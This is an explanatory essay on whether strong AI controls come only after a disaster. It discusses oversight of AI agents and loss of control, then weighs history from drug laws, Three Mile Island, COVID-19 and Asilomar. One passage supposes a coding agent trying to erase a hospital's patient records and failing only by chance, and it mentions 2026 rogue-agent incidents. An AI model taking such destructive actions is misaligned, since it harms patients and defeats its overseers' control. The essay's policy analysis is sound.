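# Do societies need a disaster before they keep control of advanced AI?

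## What does it mean to keep control of AI, and what is the dispute?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do long pieces of work with little supervision, and the people who build, study and regulate them disagree about what it will take for humans to keep control of them. Many people expect governments and companies to accept serious controls only after an AI system has caused a disaster. They expect AI to follow the pattern of nuclear power and banking, where tighter international rules came after a large accident or crash.

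At least one head of an AI company seems to share the expectation. NDTV reported in *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the author of a standard AI textbook, had described a private remark by a chief executive. The executive thought the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the 1986 nuclear accident in Soviet Ukraine, because governments would then regulate AI. The remark is second-hand and Russell did not name the executive, so it shows little more than that the view exists.

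In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that US-China rivalry and weak international institutions make binding global rules on AI close to impossible for now. They say a crisis may be the only thing that breaks the deadlock. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), urged governments to ban it now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

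The answer affects what people should do now. If controls cannot come before a disaster, the useful work is to prepare for its aftermath, and Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaty texts that governments could adopt quickly in a crisis. If controls can come earlier, waiting for a disaster takes an unnecessary risk. And if disasters often lead to no controls, a society that waits for one may suffer the harm and still lack controls.

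### Meaningful oversight

Meaningful oversight exists when people can see what an AI system does, understand it well enough to judge it, and stop or correct it in time. Published definitions are similar. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight of automated decision-making in general as the active involvement of a person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Under the test in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a signature on a form is not enough by itself.

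In their example, a hospital uses an AI tool that examines head scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability score. A radiologist reviews the highlighted regions, interprets the images and decides what to do. Her oversight is meaningful as long as she can look at the scan as well as the score, would recognise a bleed that the tool missed, and can change the diagnosis before treatment starts. If the hospital cuts her time per scan so far that she can only confirm the score, she no longer has meaningful oversight, even though she still signs every report.

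Oversight can also fail for less visible reasons. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists four conditions: knowledge of the system and of what an intervention would do, the power to intervene, self-control, and fitting intentions. Even with a good screen and a working stop button, an exhausted overseer may not have enough self-control, and one whose bonus depends on never halting the system may not have fitting intentions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a person "in the loop", whose check is part of the process, has no meaningful control if the evidence is wrong or the check comes after the damage. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) relays a legal scholar's warning that the overseer can still become a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs responsibility for failures they could not realistically prevent.

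Loss of control is the opposite extreme from meaningful oversight. The 2026 AI Safety Report, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Between the two extremes is a wide range of situations in which oversight has become nominal but people could still restore it. Other writers draw the line elsewhere. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition of the term and warned that the confusion could make early warnings hard to identify.

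### Coding agents, and why they are hard to oversee

Much of the evidence on oversight concerns coding agents. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain that a chatbot only answers, while an AI agent acts to pursue a goal by planning, breaking the goal into smaller ones, using tools and choosing its next step. A coding agent works this way on software, over many steps and with little human direction. If a programmer asks it to make a payment page load faster, for example, it reads the existing code, edits some files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass.

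By September 2026, OpenAI had a system that could complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would have taken a skilled researcher days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company was getting more than three days of research output from its agents for each day of human work. Such comparisons with human working time need some care. The evaluation group METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that test tasks are usually self-contained and that the human doing them starts without context, like a new hire.

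Baum and colleagues use an office example to show why the usual idea of oversight is hard to apply to agents. A research leader puts an agent in charge of her correspondence, and it handles dozens of items an hour. If she approves each reply, she is back to overseeing single decisions and loses the time she hoped to save. If she only reviews patterns at the end of the week, she may learn that the agent leaked confidential information days after the message went out. Baum and colleagues propose moving more of the control to before and after the work. She would set rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask, then inspect the logs and revise the rules. This is a philosophical argument about what good oversight would require, and it doesn't establish whether busy people would write adequate rules or read the logs.

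Agents are also harder to control because they can act faster than a person can follow. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that familiar tools like an emergency off-switch or a rollback to an earlier state may not always work on them. A rollback, for example, cannot make a secret private again once an agent has published it. The paper also notes that effective oversight can be so expensive that it undermines the reason for using an agent. This gives the businesses that gain most from agents an ongoing reason to supervise them lightly.

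### Disasters, warning shots and near misses

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a scale for AI failures. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event that causes actual harm, such as injury or disruption of critical infrastructure. A serious incident is one where the harm includes a death or something of similar gravity. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community and may exceed its capacity to cope. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to harm.

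That scale measures harm. The dispute over control also turns on what people do afterwards, and it needs a few more terms.

A *triggering disaster* is an event with deaths or comparable visible harm that pushes a society to adopt new controls. A fatal accident that changes no rules is a disaster but not a triggering one. Chernobyl is the usual example of a triggering disaster, and Wilkinson and colleagues credit it with prompting agreement on international nuclear safety norms.

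A *warning shot* is an event short of irreversible catastrophe that reveals a danger and could prompt action against it. It need not kill anyone. Some commentators consider the Hugging Face incident, one of the rogue-agent incidents of 2026, a warning shot. The incident is named after a company that hosts AI models.

A *near miss* is a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, a coding agent might try to erase a hospital's patient records and fail only because its password had expired that morning. This near miss becomes a warning shot only if the hospital's engineers find the failed command in the log and understand it.

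### Two claims that people run together

The *necessity claim* is that strong controls on AI will not come without a disaster. The *sufficiency claim* is that a disaster will produce strong controls. The chief executive's remark to Russell combines the two: governments will not act until something terrible happens, and then they will. But either claim could be true without the other. Wilkinson and colleagues come close to the necessity claim for global rules, yet they write that crises "have not reliably produced good governance", and they expect the result to depend on preparation. People might also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that after an AI-assisted biological attack, for instance, AI companies might argue that they must hurry to build better defences.

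A society can have a disaster or not, and strong controls can follow or not, which gives four combinations:

| | Strong controls | No strong controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Disaster** | Fits both claims | Counts against the sufficiency claim |
| **No disaster** | Counts against the necessity claim | Fits both claims |

It is easy to read too much into the two cells that fit both claims. When controls follow a disaster, they may already have been coming, and a similar disaster elsewhere may not have led to controls. Having neither a disaster nor controls, which is roughly how Wilkinson and colleagues describe the situation of the most advanced AI, gives only weak support to the necessity claim, because the world would look the same today if controls were coming later without a disaster.

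Few people hold either claim without exceptions, so it helps to state both as probabilities. The necessity claim is that the chance of strong controls without a disaster is close to zero. The sufficiency claim is that the chance of strong controls given a disaster is close to one. A single counterexample does not refute either claim, but a run of them would.

The familiar argument that safety rules are "written in blood" also leaves out the disasters that led to no rules. Suppose a historian lists ten safety regimes and finds a disaster behind nine of them. That is some evidence that regimes seldom arise without one. But if ninety comparable disasters took place over the same period, including those nine, only one in ten led to a regime, and the other eighty-one are not on the historian's list. Testing the sufficiency claim requires starting from a list of disasters and counting how many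 led to a regime. Wilkinson and colleagues chose most of their cases because rules did follow, though they include the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a cautionary tale.

Both claims also assume that the society can still act after the disaster. If the disaster is a loss of control that nobody can reverse, it will be too late to pass a law.

### Weak and strong controls

Whether societies need a disaster first depends heavily on what counts as control. Weak controls require a company to disclose information, for example by publishing its safety plans or reporting incidents to a regulator. Strong controls limit what anyone may develop, or give someone the power to stop a system. Miotti's ban is about as strong as a control can be. Most existing efforts are weak. Wilkinson and colleagues found them limited to transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, with few constraining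 the development of the most advanced systems.

Some measures are harder to classify as weak or strong. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. This goes further than disclosure, because an overseer must be able to intervene while a system is in use, but it does not limit how capable a system may become. Kahn reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A voluntary slowdown is weak because a company can end it whenever it likes. Mandatory rules could be weak or strong, depending on what they require.

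The claim that societies need a disaster first is already false if weak controls count, since the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 without an AI disaster. The claim is much harder to dismiss if only limits on development count. Its defenders usually have these stronger controls in mind, so it is fairer to test the claim against them. Weak controls are still worth having, because a regulator has to know about a dangerous system before it can stop it.

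### Person, company and state

Control can also hold at one level and fail at another. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as layers running from front-line staff through management and organisations to regulators and government. Three levels matter most for the dispute about disasters.

For a person supervising an AI agent, control means being able to catch a bad action and stop it. For a company, it means that managers can halt or delay a system that earns money or keeps them ahead of a rival. Russell doubts that they can do so alone. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports him saying that the heads of the main AI companies would each like to "disarm", but that competitors would overtake any company that stopped and its investors would remove its head. For a state, control means that the government can make a company stop, and for a group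 of states, it means that they can hold one another to an agreement.

Evidence about control at one level does not settle whether there is control at another. If a study found that programmers approve an agent's actions without reading them, that would suggest personal supervision is weak, but the company might still be able to withdraw the agent, and a government might still be able to order it to. Conversely, a parliament can require a human overseer for every risky system while the overseers have neither the time nor the training to catch problems. The deadlock that Wilkinson and colleagues describe is about agreement between states, and they say the US can regulate its own AI industry if it chooses to.

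The levels affect one another. A law that bound every company equally would ease the trap that Russell describes, and a company whose staff cannot follow what its agents do can tell a regulator little. But a disaster could easily be necessary for treaties and not for companies. A company might tighten its supervision after one frightening near miss of its own, while governments keep failing to agree until people have died.

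## How reliably do disasters produce safety rules?

The claim that a disaster would be enough to bring strong controls on AI gets most of its support from history. Drug disasters came shortly before two of the main American drug laws, and a reactor accident changed how American utilities run nuclear plants. Research on disasters in general gives the claim less support. A disaster can make a new rule more likely for a short time, but many disasters change little, and some lead to rules that address the wrong problem.

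### How a disaster can turn into a law

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy*. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises it as three streams of activity that run through a government. The problem stream contains everything that competes for officials' attention. The policy stream contains solutions that specialists have worked out, often years earlier. The politics stream consists of party strength, interest groups and what politicians take to be the national mood. When a pressing problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, a *policy window* opens, and advocates have a short time to push their proposal through.

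Officials usually learn about problems from statistics or reports on existing programmes, which are often too dull to move them. Kingdon thought problems needed "a little push", which a *focusing event* can supply. A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event, such as a plane crash.

In an invented example, inspectors have reported for years that a state's bridges are rusting, and an engineers' association has drafted a bill for yearly inspections that no committee will take up. Then a bridge collapses at rush hour. Reporters call the engineers, the governor wants to announce something within the week, and the association hands over its draft. The governor might have announced a repair fund instead if the association had no draft ready, or nothing if a war had begun the same week.

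Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, narrowed the idea so that researchers could measure it. Under his 1997 definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or shows that harm is possible, the harm is concentrated on a place or a community, and the public hears about it at almost the same time as policymakers do. Officials and companies therefore have little time to play the event down. He says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether an event will have much political effect. In a conference draft, Birkland (2019) questioned whether happening at one place and time makes an event's causes any clearer.

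Even an event that fits the definition may not produce new rules. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that one-off events tend not to create an opportunity for policy change, and that experience of the same problem usually has to build up first. Attention also fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, then sees what the solutions would cost and loses interest. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes another obstacle, the policy monopoly, in which an established group controls both how people define an issue and who gets a say in it, so policy can go unchanged for decades.

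### Which fields learned

A legislature can pass a law after a disaster without learning anything from it, for example by just giving more money to the agencies that failed. According to Reiners (2007), in *Review of Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland counts a response as learning only when policymakers use what the disaster revealed to design a better policy.

By that standard, fields differ greatly. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Oil spills produced the clearest success. Congress had failed for fourteen years to agree on a law about cleaning up spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Pictures of the damage caused public outrage. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year, and DeLeo and colleagues credit it with substantial changes to prevention and response. They also credit the attacks of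 11 September 2001 with major changes to aviation security around the world.

Natural disasters led to fewer safety rules. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland traces the US earthquake programme of 1977 to concerns raised by earthquakes in Alaska and California. The programme paid for research on predicting earthquakes and reducing the damage they cause, but few states outside California planned for them. Congress created a similar programme for windstorms only in 2004, although hurricanes hit the United States far more often than large earthquakes do.

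After most natural disasters, the federal government paid for relief. From 1988 to mid-1996, its spending under the main programme for reducing future damage was less than 2% of its spending on general disaster relief, even though a study that Birkland cites estimated that such work brings four dollars in benefits for every dollar spent. Voters get relief within weeks and are grateful for it, but stronger building codes cost money now, and the people they will save don't yet know they will need them. Birkland notes that no social movement formed around the threat of natural disasters, which left the subject to a small community of professionals.

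According to a student's summary on MIT OpenCourseWare, Kingdon found transport policy more sensitive to crises than health policy, partly because the harm in transport is more concentrated. A train crash can kill many people in one place, while a failing health programme may harm as many people one at a time.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

The best-known American example began in 1937, when a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked well against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but did not test whether it was toxic, because no law required it to. It then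 sent out 633 shipments.

The medicine killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995). Many were children with sore throats. Nearly all of the 239 field inspectors and chemists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) searched for the remaining bottles, and they recovered most of the supply. The name "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not, so the FDA could charge the company with misbranding and seize the bottles. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to take it off the shelves.

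A draft replacement for the weak 1906 drug law existed before the deaths. FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* describes how Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, told a senior official in the new Roosevelt administration about the law's defects in early 1933. The resulting bill remained in Congress for five years. By 1937, Ballentine writes, the two sides had settled most of their arguments, but Congress had not passed the bill. After the deaths, Congress redrafted and passed it. Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, eight months after the first deaths according to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*.

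The disaster affected the law's content as well as its timing. *Part II* of the FDA's official history credits the public outcry with reshaping the sections on drugs. A manufacturer now had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, which was a strong control because it put the burden of proof on the seller. The agency also gained formal authority to inspect factories and could ask courts for injunctions. Congress might well have passed some version of the bill within a year or two anyway, but it added the section on new drugs to prevent another such poisoning.

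Harm from other products had not got the bill passed. The FDA had exhibited some of these products, all legal under the old law, in what a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors". They included an eyelash dye that had permanently blinded at least one woman and a radium tonic that slowly killed the people who drank it. Campbell pointed out in 1937 that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had caused and was still causing deaths and blindness. These harms built up slowly and from many sources, whereas the elixir killed its victims within about two months and a laboratory could identify the ingredient responsible.

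### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The sedative thalidomide did far more damage than the elixir. Its German maker advertised it as completely safe, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, companies sold it in 46 countries until November 1961. The drug caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe.

The United States escaped most of this because of the 1938 law. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept the drug off the American market. But the law still let companies give unapproved drugs to qualified investigators as long as the label said the drug was for research. By the time the harm became known, the firm seeking approval had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 American doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients.

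Senator Estes Kefauver already had a bill, but he had written it mainly to tighten control of the drug industry and lower prices. It lacked support in the Senate, as *Orphans in the Market* explains. In July 1962 Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide to revive the bill. Congress passed a heavily revised version without most of the price provisions, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, about eleven months after the drug's withdrawal.

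Under the 1938 rules, a company could sell a new drug after submitting safety data unless the FDA objected in time. The 1962 law required the FDA to approve the drug first. It also required companies to prove that their drugs worked and gave the FDA control over clinical trials.

Only some of the 1962 rules addressed what had gone wrong. The controls on drug trials did, because thalidomide had reached American patients through trials. The requirement to prove effectiveness did not. *New Rules for New Drugs* points out that nobody disputed whether thalidomide worked. Reformers wanted that requirement for other reasons, and the birth defects gave them a chance to pass it. Some critics think the result was harmful. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the 1938 and 1962 rules "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and blames them for entrenching animal tests.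 Thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals, so the tests that Congress encouraged could have missed the harm that prompted the law. This is a serious objection to the choice of test, but a weaker one to requiring approval before sale, which had just protected most Americans from the drug.

The thalidomide case also shows that a country can act on a disaster that happened mostly elsewhere. The United States passed a far-reaching law after seeing what had happened to European families and how narrowly it had avoided the same harm. Britain, where many of the victims lived, set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs and a system for doctors to report side effects, according to *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*.

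### Three Mile Island and the nuclear industry's own inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of one of its reactors. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the reactor core melted. The containment building held, nobody died in the accident, and most people nearby received very small doses of radiation. Many thousands left their homes for several days, and the reactor never ran again. Because nobody died, the accident was closer to a warning than to a disaster, although people often cite it as an example of safety rules that were adopted only after people had died.

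Unlike in 1937, no stalled bill was waiting when the accident at Three Mile Island happened. But the knowledge needed to prevent it already existed. In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling, but they recovered in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors then urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but the warning never reached the control room at Three Mile Island.

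President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported in October 1979. It found serious faults in operator training and in how the industry passed on lessons from earlier mishaps, and it called on the industry to set and enforce its own standards of excellence. By December, nine months after the accident, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

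INPO sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to inspect each plant, grade it and report to the utility's chief executive. It also sends accounts of equipment failures and mistakes to all the other operators, much as airlines share reports of near misses. INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant. It has influence because executives see how their plants compare with others and insurers take an interest in its grades. The utilities had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident at the worst-run plant could have turned the public against all of them.

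American plants have not had a comparable accident since. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning after 1979, so their effects are hard to separate.

Birkland judged that the accident had "less concrete results" in politics than the *Exxon Valdez* spill. His reasons are that the accident's effects were intangible, whereas everyone could see oil on a beach, and that nuclear power was already a highly polarised subject. The containment had worked, but the plant had come close to something worse, so supporters and opponents of nuclear power could both cite the accident as evidence. The utilities could found INPO without settling that argument.

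INPO may be hard for AI companies to copy, because conditions in the nuclear industry were unusually favourable. Most American utilities had regional monopolies in 1979, so a utility could tell another how its pumps had failed without losing customers. AI companies compete directly, and explaining how a system failed might also show a rival how the system works.

### COVID-19 and preparation for the next pandemic

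A large death toll does not guarantee a strong response. COVID-19 did not produce one, although estimates of excess deaths worldwide start at about 15 million.

DeLeo and colleagues found that the pandemic fit Birkland's definition poorly. It was harmful and rare, but neither sudden nor confined to one place. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, and the first confirmed American case came three weeks later. American health officials knew about the outbreak before most of the public did.

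COVID-19 dominated the political agenda in the United States. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of new diseases in the *New York Times* and in congressional debates from 1995 to 2020. Mentions rose more sharply with COVID-19 than with SARS, Ebola, bird flu or swine flu. Congress passed eleven laws on the pandemic between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion economic package. These laws paid for testing and treatment, supported businesses and households, and relaxed the rules of existing programmes, but none changed institutions to prevent another pandemic.

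The count ends in the third quarter of 2020, so it leaves out what governments did once the emergency had eased. That would be a fairer test, because few legislators would redesign the public health system while hospitals were filling up.

The most ambitious attempt was an international treaty, which member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) began drafting from scratch in 2021. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding, on 20 May 2025. But countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about dangerous pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data in return for fair access to the vaccines and treatments that companies develop from them. In November 2026 member states were still negotiating the annex and hoped to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize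 Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even if they meet that date, more than seven years will have passed since the COVID-19 pandemic began, and governments will then have to ratify the agreement.

Negotiators disagree about how much the delay matters. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. One of the agreement's architects worried about losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). The latest round went better, and Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on both access and benefit sharing (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026).

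Governments have responded to the pandemic weakly and slowly, though they did amend the WHO's older health regulations in 2024. They still disagree about what each country should get, and the pandemic probably made that dispute harder to settle. Poorer countries had watched richer ones buy up the early vaccines, so they had good reason to refuse a treaty that asked them to share samples without a firm promise in return.

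### September 11 and the decline of disaster response

A disaster can also produce a fast and sweeping law that makes people less safe from other dangers. The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 improved aviation security, but Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that it also damaged the United States' ability to deal with natural disasters.

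The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. Failures in areas such as intelligence and immigration control let them happen. The emergency response went fairly well for an event on that scale. At the Pentagon, the local fire department took command, and New York moved its emergency centre twice and kept working. Little about the attacks suggested that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which supports states and cities after disasters, needed a new structure.

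In November 2002, fourteen months after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Homeland Security Act, which created a large new department and put FEMA inside it. A national commission had proposed a homeland security agency built around FEMA several months before the attacks, so a plan was available when the political pressure to act became intense. The Bush administration was reluctant at first but agreed under that pressure. The intelligence agencies and the FBI, which had the best chance of preventing another attack, stayed outside the department. FEMA and the other agencies that moved were politically weaker and less able to resist.

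The Department of Homeland Security moved FEMA's role in preparing for disasters to a separate office. Federal plans put terrorism ahead of floods and storms, and grants paid for equipment to deal with chemical and biological attacks. For a time the grant formula gave every state an equal amount, so smaller cities had plenty of money while New York and Washington had too little. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in August 2005, more than a thousand people died, and the federal response was slow and confused even though forecasters had predicted the storm.

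FEMA's move does not explain all of this. Birkland himself says the agency's decline began before the attacks, when the administration cancelled a programme that helped communities reduce their risks. He also concedes that Katrina might have overwhelmed even the stronger FEMA of the 1990s, and local officials in New Orleans did not carry out their own plan. His criticism of the reorganisation still holds up well, because its designers moved FEMA, which had not failed, and left out several agencies that had.

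Congress partly corrected the mistake in 2006 by returning the preparedness work to FEMA, but FEMA remained inside the Department of Homeland Security. Birkland concluded that the chance for larger reform had passed about three years after Katrina, as attention shifted to the financial crisis and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

### Counting the disasters that changed nothing

Well-known cases are a poor guide to how often disasters lead to rules, because people remember a disaster partly for the law that followed. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) says scholars commonly observe that new regulation follows crises, tragedies or scandals. An older version of the FDA's history says 1938 was neither the first nor the last time Congress passed a public health bill only after a disaster. Both observations start from laws, so they leave out the disasters that changed nothing,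 as does the historian's list of safety regimes in the earlier example.

Suppose 20 of 25 major safety laws each followed a different disaster, but the same fields had 400 disasters in total. Then only 5% of the disasters were followed by such a law.

Disasters can make laws much more likely even if most disasters don't lead to one. To measure the effect, the historian has to know how often laws pass in years without a disaster. Suppose she goes through each field's record year by year and finds 400 years with a disaster, in which legislatures passed 20 laws, and 2,000 years without one, in which they passed the other five. The chance of a law is 5% in a disaster year and 0.25% in a quiet year, so a disaster makes a law 20 times as likely.

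Repeated disasters help explain why the belief that disasters produce safety rules is so persuasive. If each disaster in a field had an independent 5% chance of producing a law, the chance that at least one had done so after *n* disasters would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 50% at the fourteenth. A field with frequent accidents would eventually get a law and a story about the accident that led to it, even though each accident would probably have changed nothing. Someone who expects the next AI disaster to bring controls is relying on the chance for a single disaster, which in this example is only 5%.

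The invented numbers leave out differences between disasters, and the worst ones might lead to new rules much more often. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues tested this with real data from 85 countries in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (2021). They began with the disasters and then looked for policy changes. Under a UN programme, governments had scored their own progress on 22 disaster-protection measures, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the change in these scores between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with each country's floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards in the earlier period. They measured those hazards against the country's own long-term average, because a flood that is ordinary in one country may be extraordinary in another.

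The study found that countries with more frequent or more severe disasters than usual did not improve their policies more than others, and on several measures they improved slightly less. This held for deaths, people affected and economic losses, including after accounting for national income. About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but being hit harder than usual did not predict which ones did. Chile and Japan both had economic losses far above their averages, but Chile reported one of the largest improvements of any country and Japan reported none.

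Japan's score shows the limits of the data. The period includes the 2011 earthquake and tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident, after which Japan replaced its nuclear regulator. The UN measures covered general disaster policy, so they didn't capture that change. Governments also graded themselves, and a few years may be too short for large reforms. The study is good evidence against the idea that harm reliably leads to better protection. It is weaker evidence of what would happen after an accident that people could trace to a particular product, because no company causes an earthquake and no regulator can prevent one.

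Gun policy allows a test closer to that case, because human action causes the harm and legislators can restrict the product. *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) examines what American state legislatures did in the year after a mass shooting. Legislators introduced 15% more firearms bills, and more still when media coverage was heavy. Yet by the paper's count, mass shootings accounted for only 940 of the nearly 857,000 firearm deaths between 1989 and 2014. So legislators do respond to dramatic events out of proportion to the number of deaths.

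But the laws that passed often loosened gun restrictions. In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of such laws doubled in the year after a mass shooting. The economists found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, or on laws passed under Democratic control. Legislators who believe that armed citizens deter attackers can see a shooting as a reason for more guns. An AI-assisted attack could similarly divide people between those who want to restrict the most capable systems and those who want to build better defences quickly.

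### What separated the productive cases

The five cases differ in ways that help explain their results:

| Case | Was a proposal ready? | Did the response fit the failure? | Who could have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Yes, a bill that began in 1933 | Closely, after Congress redrafted it | Industry, but most disputes were settled by 1937 |
| Thalidomide | Yes, Kefauver's bill | Partly | Opponents of price controls, which Congress largely removed |
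| Three Mile Island | Only the technical lessons | Closely, on training and shared experience | A polarised Congress, which INPO did not need |
| COVID-19 | No treaty text | Unclear until the annex is finished | Any large group of states |
| September 11 and FEMA | Yes, a plan for a new agency | Poorly | Agencies strong enough to stay out |

Five chosen cases can only suggest explanations, but they do show that the size of the harm does not predict the response. COVID-19 killed the most people and led to the slowest action, while Three Mile Island killed nobody and changed an industry within a year.

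Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* lists several conditions for change: media attention, an issue that matters to much of the public, organised advocates, and existing policy ideas. All five events had the public's attention, so attention cannot explain why their outcomes differed. Existing ideas mattered more. When a proposal was ready, legislators could pass it while people were still alarmed. States negotiating the pandemic treaty had to start from nothing, and they were still bargaining years after the alarm had faded.

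A ready proposal is useful only if it deals with what went wrong, and someone has to know whether it does. By 1937 the FDA had spent years documenting the old law's defects, and its head could explain exactly why his inspectors had needed a technicality to seize a poison. In 2002, Birkland argues, the people designing the new department ignored what emergency managers and researchers already knew about disasters. In his work on natural hazards, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he similarly found that an event's effect depends partly on who makes up the policy community around it.

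A disaster is also more likely to produce safety rules when its cause is easy to trace. A laboratory could find the poison in the elixir, and doctors could link thalidomide to birth defects in babies whose mothers had taken it. The cause of an AI failure might be much harder to trace, especially if the company that built the system holds most of the evidence.

Finally, reformers got further when their opponents could accept the result. Kefauver lost most of his price controls but got a drug law. The utilities accepted INPO's inspectors because their industry might otherwise have ended. The pandemic negotiators have not yet found such a bargain, and a treaty limiting advanced AI would need one between the United States and China. Wilkinson and colleagues' advice to draft AI treaty texts before a crisis fits this record well. The FEMA case suggests drafting more than one, because a text written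 for a cyberattack could easily otherwise be the only one available after a completely different kind of accident.

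## Have societies restrained a technology before a disaster?

If strong controls on a technology require a disaster, examples that came without one should be almost impossible to find. People usually point to three possible counterexamples from the late twentieth century. Biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974, and governments agreed to limit ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987 and banned lasers designed to blind people in 1995. Recently, the European Union and three American states have passed laws on advanced AI, also without an AI disaster.

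The three older cases can show whether restraint is possible and what made it easier, but not how often it happens.

### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another, making what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack objected that the bacteria might escape and spread tumour genes among people. Nobody knew how likely that was, and Berg put off the experiment.

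In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on inserting DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. The following February, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that depended on the risk. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and banned a few experiments outright.

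No accident prompted any of this. The closest thing to one was the discovery, around 1960, that polio vaccines given to millions of people were contaminated with SV40, which had already made biologists wary of the virus. The scientists also acted partly out of self-interest. Lawyers at Asilomar warned them that they could be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill, and many of the scientists expected politicians to step in if they did nothing.

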